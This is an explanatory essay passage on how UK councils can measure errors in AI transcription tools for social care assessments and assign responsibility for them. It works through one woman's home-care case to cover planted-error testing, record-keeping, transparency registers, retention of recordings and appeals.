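The override rate alone can't show how often the tool is wrong, because it also depends on how often officers catch errors and how often they change correct drafts. Both of those rates can be estimated by mixing planted errors with correct drafts. If officers catch a third of planted errors and hardly ever change a correct draft, an override rate of 3% means that the tool is wrong about 9% of the time. This estimate can then be checked against the sample of accepted cases.

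A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 3% to 1% after an update, the new model may be better, officers may have come to trust it too much, or a new screen may have made overriding harder. The council should plant errors again after every update before concluding that the model has improved. Setting a target for overrides would do harm, because an officer who was short of the target could meet it by overriding sound summaries.

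The log is most informative when managers compare officers who handle similar cases. If one officer overrides the tool in 8% of cases and another never does, a colleague should read a sample of each officer's cases. The first officer may be spotting faults that the second misses, or may be making decisions worse by overriding the tool, as most of the judges in the bail study did. The second might have had straightforward cases that month, but if they also missed most of the planted errors, someone else should review the files they approved.

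## Assigning responsibility, keeping records and handling appeals

A council can use planted errors and monthly samples to estimate how many faulty drafts get through, but Joan needs somebody to take responsibility for the faulty draft in her own file. Suppose that on 6 May she told the social worker she had been afraid of the bath since her fall, and the transcription tool recorded this as "manages washing at the sink". The social worker, who had two home visits that day, skimmed the draft for two minutes and signed it. The officer read it, saw no sign that Joan had trouble washing and approved three mornings.

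Other people also had a part in this. A manager had decided that staff using the tool could do two visits a day instead of one. A supplier had built the tool, and a buyer had chosen it, its template and its settings.

### Who can be held to account

Joan would normally challenge the council rather than any of these people. A judge would review the council's decision, and the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils, would consider whether the council was at fault. Data protection law also makes the council responsible for the accuracy of her record. If the tool was defective, the council might recover money from the supplier, depending on the contract.

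The social worker could also lose their professional registration. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in AI notes. The institute's researchers also heard from a manager who wanted to test whether AI would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one. The extra visit would leave less time to check the notes, which would still be in the social worker's name.

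The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes *Cornwall County Council v M*, a case that a family court heard in September 2026. An independent social worker had written five expert assessments. She said that she had used Microsoft Copilot in a limited way, had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. Later reports still contained the tool's comments on its own drafting, such as a remark that one version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination".

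The judge saw no significant problem with using Copilot for transcription, grammar and spelling. But he said the rule requiring experts to account for other people's part in a report could also apply to AI. Holding the author responsible seems fair here because an independent expert largely chooses her own tools and decides how long to spend checking, while Joan's social worker has much less control over these things.

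### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but this "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the person's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. They had no direct gauge of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters and told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on "human error". Elish accepts that the operators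 made mistakes, but thinks this account left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant. Joan's officer was also missing information, because the note didn't mention her fear.

American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although the autopilot does most of the flying. For certification purposes, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but people do this badly in an emergency. Suppliers of transcription tools rely on a similar handover. CASCAIDr explains that the tools are designed so that nothing moves forward until a worker has signed off the output. Any error that remains after that looks like the worker's failure to check.

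Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A few well-known accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians couldn't see the fault, the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and the press blamed the computer. Joan's case would also come to light slowly and without headlines, which might help the social worker. But she had the faulty sentence in front of her when she signed, so it is easier to say she should have noticed it.

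Sometimes an organisation's leaders are blamed instead. When the Victorian child protection worker used ChatGPT for a court report, the regulator ordered the department to change its practice. In the West Midlands, the chief constable had to answer to MPs for the invented football match. Both errors led to official investigations, which ordinary mistakes about home care rarely do.

### The case for one named decider

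If everyone shares responsibility, nobody may accept it. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands" in the case of the Therac-25, which so many programmers and executives had worked on that it was hard to identify the people responsible. If one named person makes the decision, Joan knows whom to ring, and that person has a reason to open the file because they know beforehand that the decision is theirs.

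Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility must stay with people. Accountability depends partly on penalties, which work on people because they care about their jobs, time and freedom. Software cannot be relied on to respond to penalties, because anyone with access can reset it or change what it responds to. An organisation that treats software as a responsible party creates an "ethics sink", where responsibility disappears. Schmitz and Bryson think ethics sinks result from bad design and are not an unavoidable effect of AI.

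One framework has three rules. An organisation should maintain clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI, ensure that staff can verify the system's output, and use AI only where it doesn't weaken the organisation's ability to carry out the law faithfully or provide long-term stability.

Under the first rule, the accountable person must have both discretion and something to lose. Schmitz and Bryson use Elish's term for people who face the penalty but lack discretion, so the two arguments are closer than they first seem. Australia's assessment delegates would not meet the rule, because they formally make home care decisions but can't change the funding level. Joan's officer would meet it, provided the council gave the officer time to read the file.

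The second rule is harder to satisfy than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They say people can always verify outputs in a bureaucracy as long as its laws and decisions remain readable. Their example is a tool that highlights where two documents disagree. An officer can quickly check the highlighted points, but would have to read both documents to find a disagreement the tool missed, and there may be no time for that. The paper is also theoretical and doesn't test the framework in a working agency.

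### Matching responsibility to control

The council can name one officer to answer to Joan without assuming that the officer deserves all the blame. The officer should explain the decision, take her call and be able to correct the mistake. When the council investigates the cause, it should ask what each person could have done differently.

| Person | What they control | What they should answer for |
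|---|---|---|
| Social worker | What goes in the final note | Errors that a careful check in the time allowed would catch, and facts she saw but left out |
| Officer | The number of mornings and the reasons | The decision, and reading the papers it depends on |
| Manager | Visits per day and time for checking | Errors that got through because staff had no time |
| Buyer | The choice of tool, its settings and its testing | Faults that a reasonable test would have found, and records that nobody arranged to keep |
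| Supplier | The model, its updates and its default settings | Defects, undisclosed changes and broken contract terms |

If the schedule allowed only a two-minute check, disciplining the social worker would not fix the cause. She is still partly responsible, though, because she had seen the laundry in the bath and could have recorded it in a few seconds.

Individual staff can't detect some faults, such as Parker's example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. A social worker sees one note at a time, so the council has to compare hundreds to find it. But Parker says councils have no detailed information on how rival tools compare for accuracy or bias, so even a careful buyer may choose badly. According to Hilborne, Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE thinks it unrealistic to expect suppliers to change their designs unprompted. Buyers will therefore have to ask for changes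 in the contract.

In the United States, Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for enforceable accountability for the use of AI by agencies and their vendors. In England, when the government published its November guidance, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting" the use of AI (Department of Health and Social Care). The guidance is non-statutory, so Joan can't rely on it as she could on a duty in the Care Act.

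*Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026), from the regulator Social Work England, describes a roundtable where participants debated whether detailed instructions would conflict with holding each social worker accountable for how they use AI. This objection seems weak, because a surgeon who follows a checklist is still accountable for the operation. A written standard for checking would also protect a social worker who had met it. Participants also worried that detailed guidance would soon be out of date, and some preferred broad principles for that reason. This concern is more convincing.

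### A record of the decision

Social workers already have to keep records that show how they reach decisions, under professional standards cited in Bromley Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a procedure for the London council's adult care staff. When AI contributes, the record needs a few more details. Joan's might read:

> Helen Price, care funding officer, decided on three mornings a week from 1 June after reading the assessment note of 6 May and the hospital letter. She gave as her reasons that Mrs Marsh manages washing at the sink, so she needs help with breakfast and dressing on the days when she is least steady. An AI transcription tool, version 4.2, drafted the assessment note. The draft and edits are saved separately from the case file.

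Helen Price has to write only the reasons and confirm which papers she read. Software can fill in the rest.

The council needs to save the output as well as the version number. Suppliers update their models, and a language model can produce different text from the same recording, so running the tool again in August wouldn't reliably recreate the note from May. The council also needs a record of the edits, to show whether the tool or the social worker introduced a mistake. If the draft said "afraid of the bath" and the social worker deleted it, she needs to explain why. If the draft already said "manages washing", the council should look at the tool and at how much time she had to check the draft.

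Councils can lose the AI draft of a case note without noticing. When staff copy the finished note into the case system, the draft may stay with the supplier until it is deleted. The contract should therefore let the council export both versions. The council should keep the draft out of the main file, because otherwise the next AI summary could repeat a false remark about suicide that a social worker had already removed.

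The record should also show which passages of later documents were written by AI. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) expresses concern about findings that staff use AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans, because the AI may then be shaping the details of the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute has recommended making AI-generated care records clearly identifiable, for instance with watermarks.

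### Notice to Joan and public registers

Joan can't question a note's wording effectively if she doesn't know that software wrote the first draft. Her statutory rights over automated decisions don't apply when an officer is meaningfully involved, and a general privacy notice may say only that the council "may use AI". The decision letter could explain more in four sentences:

> We used AI software to record your conversation on 6 May and to draft the notes. Your social worker checked them. Helen Price read the notes and chose three mornings. You can ask us for the notes and the transcript, and for the recording until 25 June.

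The second sentence should appear only if it is true. The social worker should also tell Joan about the software before she starts recording, but Joan may have forgotten by the time the letter comes, and she won't know until then whether she has anything to dispute.

Public registers give more general notice. In Britain, public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish descriptions of their tools, including each tool's purpose and effect on decisions. The government made this mandatory for central departments in 2024. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) counted 59 records in May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, on the OECD's AI policy site, counted 125 in 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial count, has since reached 136 records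 from 73 public bodies.

According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025. The target covered only tools the departments had identified by March 2025, and excluded their attached public bodies. Illingworth notes that the Home Office's two asylum tools, both rolled out after March 2025, were still missing from the register in October 2026. An exemption may explain their absence. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets organisations withhold information that could, for example, prejudice law enforcement or help people game a process.

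The guidance only encourages councils to publish records. At least 85 local authorities have used one brand of transcription tool, which is more than the total number of public bodies on the register. Many councils must therefore be using such tools without a published record. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to require councils to publish records.

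A legal requirement may not be enough. Australian federal agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, many agencies' statements were hard to find or not very informative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Even a complete register would describe a tool only in general, so Joan would still need the letter to find out whether anyone had used it in her case.

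### How long to keep the evidence

Many tools count the retention period from the day of the recording, but Joan can't know she needs the recording until she gets the decision. If the council sends its letter on 28 May, 22 days after the visit, a tool that deletes audio after 30 days leaves her eight days to read the letter, talk to her daughter and object. The council could instead keep the recording for four weeks from the date of the letter, until 25 June, which would mean holding it for 50 days in all.

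Lefley points out that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it for a criminal case. Home care is different because most recordings will never matter to anyone, and they contain a lot of private conversation. People normally have 12 months to complain about adult social care, but keeping every recording for a year would create the large store that short retention is meant to prevent.

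A reasonable compromise is to delete the recording on the date given in the letter unless somebody has objected, but keep the passages of transcript that support the eligibility findings. Someone who complains in the tenth month would then have some evidence, although the passages could contain the tool's mistakes. JUSTICE wants judges, practitioners, regulators and people affected by care decisions to agree the standard for family courts together. Councils could set a standard for home care in the same way, with advice from older people who have had an assessment.

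### Joan's appeal

Joan's daughter objects on 19 June. She asks for seven mornings and for the cost of the private carer she has been paying to come on the other four since 1 June. At £25 a visit, that cost will reach £1,000 after ten weeks.

The council should give the appeal to an officer who had no part in the first decision. The reviewer starts with the daughter's letter, the hospital letter and a visit to Joan, and writes a provisional view before opening the AI-drafted note or Helen Price's reasons. A reviewer who read "manages washing at the sink" first would probably agree with Price that three mornings was sensible. AI can help later, for instance by finding every mention of the bath in a long transcript, but the reviewer shouldn't ask it for a new summary of the case.

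At the visit Joan says she is afraid of the bath, and it is still full of laundry. The reviewer approves seven mornings from 10 August. That settles her future care, but the £1,000 depends on whether the council made a mistake in May. Joan says she told the social worker about her fear, but according to the note she manages. The social worker has since moved to another council and can't remember the conversation.

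According to the letter, the recording would be available until 25 June, but nobody had changed the supplier's default setting, so the tool deleted it on 5 June. The saved draft contains the same phrase as the final note, which helps the social worker because it shows that she didn't remove anything. But the draft can't show what Joan said, and neither can the reviewer's own visit, because Joan's fear might have developed over the summer. If the reviewer treats the signed note as the best evidence, Joan's claim will fail because the recording is missing, even though twenty seconds of audio would have decided it.

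An accurate transcript would have made up for the loss, if the council had kept one. So would a line from the social worker on 6 May saying that the bath was full of laundry, because it would have made Joan's account much more believable than the note.

When the council has lost a recording it promised to keep, it should give Joan the benefit of the doubt if her account is plausible and nothing else contradicts it. Lefley warns of a "liar's dividend", in which people falsely dispute a record because they know no recording exists. Some people may try this, but for a £1,000 refund, an occasional false claim would do less harm than penalising honest people for the council's mistake. A court would need to be much more cautious in a child protection case, where a false denial could put a child at risk.

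### Using the result to correct the tool

The reviewer's decision should go to the people who can prevent the same mistake, with a short note on where the mistake began. In Joan's case, the tool left out her fear, a rushed check missed the omission, and the recording was destroyed because nobody had changed a setting. The manager can restore the time for checking, and the buyer can correct the setting the same day. The council should send the supplier a description of the fault, without Joan's name or transcript, and ask for a written reply by a fixed date.

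The council can then write a short invented interview in which a proud applicant mentions being afraid of the bath, and run it through the tool several times. If the tool keeps leaving out the fear, the template may need a heading for what the applicant avoids doing and why. The council should repeat the test after each update and add this omission to the errors it plants for staff to find.

Other files may contain the same fault, and most of those affected won't have appealed. The council could search the notes written since the tool was introduced for "manages washing", then have a social worker ring the people described that way and ask when they last had a bath. The social worker should start with those who live alone and have no relative to complain for them.
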